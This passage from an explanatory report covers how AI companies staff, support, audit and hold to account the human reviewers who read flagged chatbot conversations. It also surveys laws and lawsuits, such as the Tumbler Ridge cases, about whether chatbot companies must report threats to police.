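Care should continue after reviewers leave. Kanyanya said many of the Kenyan moderators were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped. Among TikTok moderators in Africa, 47% of those who had left had at least moderate-to-severe distress, compared with 32% of those still working. The most distressed people may be the most likely to leave, so this doesn't prove that symptoms persist or get worse. But a company that surveys only its current staff will miss some of the people it has harmed. Companies should pay for therapy for at least two years after reviewers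 leave, including reviewers employed by contractors. Two years is a judgement, because no study has tested how long people need therapy.

### Why a single debriefing session is a bad idea

A 2002 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that single sessions of psychological debriefing with individuals didn't prevent PTSD. In these structured sessions, people describe what they saw and felt. A manager may want to hold one with the whole team after a reviewer learns that a user has died, but the trials in the review tested sessions with individuals.

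Debriefing may even do harm. In one trial with burns patients, 26% of those who were debriefed had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who weren't. The debriefed group had worse burns to begin with, which may account for some of the difference. Researchers suspect that going over an event in detail can strengthen the memory, or interrupt a recovery that most people make on their own. Under England's national guidelines, clinicians should not offer debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD.

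These trials involved single events such as accidents, so they can't show exactly how debriefing would affect reviewers. They are still a good reason not to make anyone relive a case. The supervisor can tell the reviewer what happened, take over the remaining work and ask what would help. Reviewers should be able to talk or go home, whichever they prefer. Someone should check on the reviewer again after a few days and after a month, and arrange treatment if symptoms persist.

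### A sample week

This plan allows a first-tier reviewer 15 hours of serious cases a week, an average of three hours a day, and includes one much lighter day.

| Day | Serious cases, at most | Other work | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3.5 hours | Probably harmless cases | Ten-minute private talk with a supervisor |
| Tuesday | 3.5 hours | Sample of discarded flags | One hour of clinical supervision in a small group |
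| Wednesday | 1 hour | Writing test cases and updating guidance | Paid time for therapy or anything else the reviewer chooses |
| Thursday | 3.5 hours | Rereading quick dismissals | Optional half-hour with colleagues, without managers |
| Friday | 3.5 hours | Probably harmless cases | News of what happened after earlier cases, for those who want it |

Reviewers can't know whether a case is serious until they have read some of it. Once a reviewer marks a case as serious, the software should therefore count all the time spent on it toward that person's daily limit for such cases, and assign easier work when the limit is near. Hidden test cases should count too, because an invented suicide note can be as upsetting as a real one. Nobody should start a serious case in the last half-hour of a shift, when there is little time to recover before going home.

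Friday's feedback would require the company to find out more than it usually does. It could ask trusted contacts whether they reached the user and ask the police what they found. Even a general report, such as the number of contacts who said an alert had helped, might make the work feel less pointless.

### Who can stop a reviewer's exposure

Reviewers must be able to stop reading at any moment, without asking permission or explaining why. If the case is urgent, they should be able to pass it to a colleague immediately with one button. Their supervisor and the clinical supervisor should also be able to take them off live cases. The clinical supervisor should tell managers only that the reviewer is unavailable for that work, and for how long.

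Reviewers must also keep their full pay when they stop, unlike the moderators UNI interviewed who lost pay for switching off disturbing material. Stopping mustn't hurt their accuracy record, chance of promotion, contract or work permit. Outsourced reviewers need the same guarantee, and the AI company should pay for the lost hours so that the outsourcing firm has no reason to discourage them from stopping.

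A reviewer who disagrees with being taken off live cases should be able to ask another clinician for a second opinion. Otherwise people who enjoy the work, or fear being moved out of it for good, may hide their symptoms. The company can count how often people on each team stop reviewing, without recording their names. If a team of 100 goes for months without anyone stopping, its reviewers probably don't believe they can.

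## Checking the work and answering for it

A company can't learn from a wrong decision if nobody recorded what the reviewer saw or why they decided as they did. Regulators, courts and users who appeal may later need the same record, so the company should start it as soon as a reviewer opens the case.

### What to log for each decision

The table shows an invented log entry for the fired man. Software can fill in the times, the material opened and the version numbers, so reviewers only have to write their judgements.

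| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Times | He sent the message at 21.14 on Tuesday; a reviewer opened the case at 21.52 and passed it up at 22.20 |
| Material opened | The flagged messages, the chatbot's replies and two weeks of messages about his manager |
| Versions in use | Classifier 14, violence policy 6 |
| First judgement | Escalate (recorded before the reviewer saw the score) |
| Evidence | Links to his questions about the car park and the police |
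| Unknowns | Whether he owns a gun or has threatened the manager directly |
| Recommendation | Lower-priority police referral, from a threat assessor |
| Decision | No referral, from the senior person on call, with reasons |
| Dissent | The threat assessor still favours a referral |
| Next step | Check the account again in seven days, or at the next worrying message |

The version numbers let the company find every case it decided under an old rule.

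A log like this also records people's worst moments, so for ordinary dismissals the company could delete the messages after a few months and keep only the decision and the times. It should keep the evidence longer when it has contacted the police or a relative, or when the case fell just short of the threshold, because people are most likely to challenge these decisions.

### Who may overrule a reviewer

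Any reviewer should be able to send a case to a higher tier, and no manager should be able to stop them. Only a named person at the next tier who has read the conversation should be able to close a case that a reviewer wanted to escalate. Executives can set the policy, but they shouldn't decide individual cases unless they are the senior person on call, and public relations staff shouldn't take part at all.

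A reviewer who has spent an hour with a frightening conversation may overestimate the danger, and a colleague who has seen hundreds of similar cases can be right to overrule them. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about Van Rootselaar, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. An outsider would need to know what each side argued at the time to judge whether that was reasonable.

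Everyone involved in a disputed decision should write down their view before the discussion starts, and the software should prevent later changes. A dissenter should be able to ask a second senior person to decide, within minutes for an emergency and within a day otherwise. If that person also disagrees with the dissenter, the decision stands, but a panel that doesn't know who took which side should review the case later. If dissenters object in 200 cases a year and the panel agrees with them in 120, the company has to change its rule or the people applying it. If it agrees in only ten, the senior staff are probably deciding well.

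Written dissent might become evidence against a company, and its lawyers may object to it for that reason. But employees described OpenAI's internal debate to journalists even though there was no public record of it. A company with good reasons for a decision is better off having them in writing than relying on people's memories after a shooting.

### How to review a missed case

Warnings in a user's messages look obvious once that user has killed someone, so a fair test of the reviewer who dismissed them has to exclude hindsight. The company can remove the outcome, mix the case with 19 similar ones and give all 20 to ten other reviewers. If six of them also dismiss it, punishing the original reviewer would not fix the problem. If only one does, the company should look at the original reviewer's training, hours and queue that day before deciding that they were careless. Reviewers may recognise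 a famous case, which makes the test less reliable, so the company should run it quickly or change the details.

The inquiry should also cover the decisions before the last one. Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had become attached to Google's chatbot Gemini. His father alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks. If so, it would be more useful to find out whether anyone ever saw all 38 flags together than who handled the last one.

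Someone outside the reviewer's chain of managers should lead the inquiry. The company should discipline people only for deliberate misconduct, such as closing cases unread or looking up a former partner. Reviewers who fear punishment for honest mistakes will hide them, or escalate everything to protect themselves. Each inquiry should end with specific changes, with a person responsible for each change and a deadline. The company should hold the same inquiry when it sends the police to a harmless person's home, although such cases rarely make the news.

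### Auditing dismissed cases

A company needs to have experienced reviewers reread a random sample of dismissed cases to find the missed cases that no one reports to it.

Suppose reviewers dismiss 10,000 cases a day, and auditors reread a random 300 of them and find nothing serious. If 1% of the dismissed cases were serious, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean audit is therefore still just about compatible with 100 serious cases being wrongly dismissed every day. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of serious cases after a clean sample is roughly three divided by the sample size.

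| Dismissals reread, none serious | True rate may be up to | Wrong dismissals a day, among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

Auditing 300 cases at five minutes each takes 25 hours. A company that did this every day would need seven or eight extra staff and would audit 9,000 cases in a month. The monthly figure is valid only if the classifier, the rules and users' behaviour stay much the same.

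A company should also be suspicious of an audit that finds no missed cases. In the staffing example without a second filter, reviewers dismiss nearly 10,000 cases a day, of which 180 are serious, so a random sample of 300 should contain five or six. Finding none might mean that the reviewers are better than expected, or that the auditors are missing cases too. If auditors recognise only 70% of serious cases, the upper limit on the share of dismissed cases that are serious rises from 1% to about 1.4% after 300 clean ones. The company can measure how many serious cases auditors recognise by hiding known ones in the audit. It should also mix in some cases that reviewers escalated, so that auditors don't assume reviewers considered every case harmless.

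Auditing the dismissals that look riskiest, such as those with high classifier scores, is a good way to find mistakes to learn from, but random samples are better for estimating how many there are. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily dismissals had high scores, and auditors read 200 of these and 100 of the others. Six serious cases among the 200 would suggest about 30 a day in the high-scoring group. Finding none among the other 100 would still be consistent with up to 270 a day in the rest.

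Auditors should also compare the share of false flags across languages and dialects. In an interview with CIVICUS Lens, *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), Harvard research fellow Caio Machado notes that some hate speech detection systems disproportionately flag African American English as offensive. He wants companies to test threat detection for similar biases. If 92% of all flags are false but 98% of those for one dialect are, the classifier may be exposing harmless speakers of that dialect to human review more often than other people.

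Police requests for user data are another check. When a request concerns a death or an attack, the company can look up whether it had flagged the user beforehand and what reviewers decided. These requests are a biased sample, since officers make them only when they suspect a chatbot was involved, but they can reveal missed cases that a random sample would probably not include.

### Measures that people can game

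Managers tend to get more of whatever they reward, even when it isn't what they wanted.

| Measure | How staff could improve it without deciding better | A better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Police referrals made | Refer more doubtful cases | Share of referrals in which police found a real danger, next to an audit of cases just below the threshold |
| Bans overturned on appeal | Make appeals slow or hard to find | Share of randomly chosen bans that a new reviewer would reverse |
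| Missed cases found | Audit less | Missed cases per 1,000 dismissals audited, with the number audited |
| Flags that a person reviewed | Click through each one in seconds | Share of wrong flags that reviewers correct and of correct flags that they dismiss |
| Agreement between reviewers | Copy the usual answer, or test them on easy cases | Agreement when reviewers read hard cases separately |

Even the better measures can be misleading on their own. A team can reduce its wrong dismissals by escalating more cases, so the company should always report wrong dismissals alongside wrong escalations. Auditors shouldn't receive bonuses that depend on the audit's result.

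### Telling users that people may read their chats

The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported said she used Claude as a diary. A sentence in a privacy policy is poor warning to someone who thinks of a chatbot that way. A company could tell new users in plain language that software checks chats for signs of serious danger, that an employee or contractor may read a chat it flags, and that the company may contact the police in an emergency. It should keep this explanation in the settings and repeat it when the rules change. To test the notice, the company could ask 1,000 users whether anyone else might read their chats, and it should improve the notice if only 300 know.

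Deciding when to tell users about human review is harder when they are suicidal. Someone who has just admitted wanting to die may stop writing if the next message is about human review, so the service should give its general warning much earlier.

A company could also tell people afterwards that someone has read their chat. For dismissed flags, it could put this information on an account page where users can look it up, because sending 10,000 messages a day would frighten many people for no good reason. After a police referral, the company should tell the user unless doing so could endanger someone or disrupt an investigation. It could limit the delay to 90 days and extend it only if the police explain in writing why they need longer.

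### Limiting what reviewers can see

Reviewers should be able to open conversations only from their queue, not by searching for a person's name. The screen can hide the user's name, email address and location until someone needs to contact a relative or emergency services. Access should end when the case closes. A reviewer who recognises the user should pass the case to a colleague.

Hospitals check who has looked at a celebrity's medical records, and an AI company can similarly search its logs for staff who opened conversations unrelated to their cases. It should apply the same checks to senior employees and contractors, because senior staff can be as curious as first-tier reviewers.

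### Appeals and correction

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide each appeal, because most people dislike admitting their own mistakes. That person should read the conversation and the user's explanation first, then the original reviewer's reasons. They should not report to the original reviewer's manager. Users should receive a reason specific enough to respond to. For example, a novelist needs to know which chapter caused the problem, not only that it violated the violence policy.

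Software alone could trigger some of OpenAI's newer penalties. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats over violence, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The user should be able to ask a person to review that decision. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. If the deactivation was a mistake, OpenAI should tell the parent as well as restore the account, because otherwise the teenager may still be in trouble at home.

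A wrong police referral is much harder to undo. The company should write to every agency that received it, explain the mistake and ask them to correct their records. It should restore the account, remove the violation from the user's history and give the user a copy of everything it sent the agencies, including the chatbot's replies. If the user had to hire a lawyer because a reviewer misread an obvious short story, the company should pay the legal fees.

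A referral can be reasonable even if police find no danger, because the message may have been one that would alarm any sensible person. The user still deserves an explanation, and possibly help with the consequences, but the company needn't tell its reviewers that they decided wrongly. These steps can't guarantee that police will delete a record or that prosecutors will drop a charge, which is a good reason to spend more time deciding before making a referral.

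### What outsiders can check so far

OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report will be about violence prevention, according to Constantin, so it may not cover the reviewers who decide on suicide alerts. OpenAI hasn't committed to particular measures, but a useful report would include the number of reviewers, their error rates, waiting times for urgent cases, the results of random audits and what the police found after referrals.

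Even a detailed report would leave the company in control of what people learn. CIVICUS Lens quotes Machado's warning that OpenAI could change its reporting threshold again, and that its pledges don't give any independent body the power to review individual decisions. The pledges also don't bind competitors. An outside auditor could help limit the company's control over information by drawing its own random sample of dismissed cases, under strict secrecy, instead of accepting one the company chose.

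Canada has come closest to this kind of check. In April 2026 Evan Solomon said the Canadian AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). The institute does not appear to have published any findings. It could learn from the protocols how reviewers should handle a threat, but it would need decision logs to learn what they actually did. The government had asked it to examine OpenAI's model and give technical advice, which is different from auditing a team of reviewers.

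Academic researchers usually have even less access. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* examines how OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek treat users' rights and welfare. Studies like this can usefully compare what companies promise and show which promises are missing, but a company with excellent published policies may still have too few staff to carry them out.

### What the law requires

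US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. A former member of OpenAI's investigations team told The Star that these reports once made up most of the team's contact with the police (*When chatbots are used to plan violence*, 2026). The newer laws on chatbots and online platforms mostly concern other duties.

| Law | Where it stands | Duty to report threats to the police | Rules on reviewers |
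|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Before a House of Commons committee | None | Would depend on later regulations |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None | None |
| New York's law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | None | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Yes for hosting services, which may include saved chats | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints to platforms; companies must disclose moderators' training |

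Laws in California and New York govern how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users. California requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to direct users at risk to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how often they make these referrals. New York requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and offering crisis resources. A company could obey both laws using only software. Both laws define companion chatbots partly by their ability to sustain a relationship with the user, so companies may dispute whether a general chatbot qualifies.

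Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes a new independent regulator and a ban on chatbots posing as humans. Chatbot operators would have duties to protect children, act responsibly and be transparent, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). They would also need crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, Global News reported.

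"Crisis intervention" could mean trained people on duty all night or an automatic message with a phone number, and whether companies have to hire anyone depends on which is meant. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. He writes that one supporter of the bill claimed settling them all now would take 1,500 pages. Even if that is right, the bill could define "crisis intervention" in a paragraph.

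By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw asked the committee to specify that platforms' safety plans must cover "content moderation processes", among other things. If the committee agrees, the regulator could ask about staffing and training as part of those processes. The government has a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments pass.

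The bill does not require companies to report violent content to the police, although British Columbia had asked for this. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said Miller had told her the government wanted reporting guidelines instead, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A reporting duty could also face a constitutional challenge. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. Making companies give private conversations to the police would add to the concern about unreasonable searches.

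The EU's Digital Services Act has a stronger rule on human review. Users of online platforms can complain when their account is suspended, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public. The rule may therefore cover features that let people publish their chats or custom chatbots, but it probably doesn't protect someone who loses an account over a private conversation.

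The act's duty to report applies more widely, to any service that stores information at a user's request, whether or not anyone else can see it. A host that learns of something suggesting a crime that threatens a person's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, even if the crime hasn't happened yet and the danger isn't imminent. If saved chats count as hosted information, chatbot companies in Europe may already have a broader duty to report threats than the one British Columbia wants. The duty would generally not cover a suicidal user who threatens nobody else, because suicide is not normally a crime.

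The European act also comes closest to regulating reviewers' working conditions. Companies it covers must describe the training and assistance they give moderators, and the very largest platforms must also report moderators' qualifications and languages. These rules require only disclosure, so a company could report a two-hour training course and still comply.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Courts may decide before legislators do whether companies have a duty to warn. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in federal court in California. They allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*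 counted 37 claims at that point. By late November there were 38 lawsuits, including British Columbia's.

Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases. American law generally doesn't require people to protect a stranger from someone else unless they have a special relationship with either person. *Tarasoff* recognised such a relationship between therapists and patients. Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a duty on AI companies to protect or warn could clarify an uncertain area of law. LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, considers the issue largely unresolved, including how courts would balance such a duty against users' privacy.

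Both sides have reasonable arguments. Like a therapist, a chatbot company may hear things that a user tells nobody else, and OpenAI had taken Van Rootselaar's messages seriously enough to ban her. But its reviewers never met her, and it has hundreds of millions of users, far more people than a therapist treats. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a warning would probably have made a difference, which is hard because the police already knew her.

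A ruling against OpenAI that depended on what its staff actually knew could encourage other companies to monitor less. Courts could avoid this by also asking what a reasonably careful company would have known.

The lawsuits could reveal how OpenAI applies its threshold. According to CIVICUS Lens, some mention that the company once locked down its offices and told San Francisco police about a threat to its own staff. The circumstances differed, but decision logs might show whether staff demanded less evidence when they were the possible victims. OpenAI gave the shooter's chats to the Canadian police after a legal request, but British Columbia obtained them only by suing. The company is also challenging an order to produce documents for the province's privacy commissioner, who is examining how it handled personal information. It could therefore face criticism in the same province for sharing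 too little with the police and for mishandling private data.

The attorneys general of eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. These suits mainly concern alleged harm to young users and OpenAI's claims about safety, so they are less likely to decide when a company must call the police.

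### A duty to report or a duty to disclose?

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante argues for a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must sometimes report dangerous patients. Like British Columbia's premier, David Eby, she doesn't think AI companies should set their own thresholds for reporting. A law would also help employees who disagree with their bosses. In June 2025, OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police could cite only company policy, which their leaders were free to interpret. With a legal duty, the staff could have asked whether the company was breaking the law.

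The comparison with banks has limits, because a report about a threat can bring armed officers to someone's door. Canadian banks send their reports to a specialist agency, which analyses them and decides what to pass to the police, and a customer may never notice. Governments could create a similar agency for threats, staffed by trained assessors. Giansante says Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Such experts might judge the conversations better than a company's staff, but many more private chats would leave the company before anyone had found a real danger.

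False alarms are another difficulty. The former OpenAI investigator, whom The Star identifies as Marple, thinks a real threat is in some ways easier to recognise in a chat than in a search query, because a chat contains much more information. But he says false alarms can come from fiction, fantasies and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot responds.

The alternative, which Geist proposed after Tumbler Ridge, is to make companies publish their standards for contacting the police. The best argument for doing this before imposing a duty to report is that nobody outside the companies knows how accurate their referrals are. A duty to report would expand a process that might already be sending police to many harmless people. Disclosure would give legislators evidence for setting a reporting threshold without sending any more private chats to the police. It could also cover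 suicide alerts, where calling the police would often be the wrong response.

The weakness of disclosure alone is that a company could publish a bad rule and follow it faithfully. People can also interpret the same wording differently, as OpenAI's employees and leaders seem to have done. Companies should therefore have to publish audited error rates, along with invented or thoroughly disguised examples of cases that meet the rule's threshold and cases that don't.

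Legislators could require this now and add a narrow duty to report later. The duty should begin when a trained person concludes that a threat to someone's life is credible, not when software flags a message. Reporting every flag would overwhelm the police with false alarms. The law should protect companies that make a careful decision in good faith, whether or not they report the user, and punish those that ignore their own reviewers without giving a reason.

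Such a law would also have to specify who counts as trained. Machado wants legislation to require human review, with professional threat assessors for ambiguous cases and a direct route to the police for imminent threats. Without such a requirement, a company could meet a duty of human review with a 12-second check like Gaggle's.
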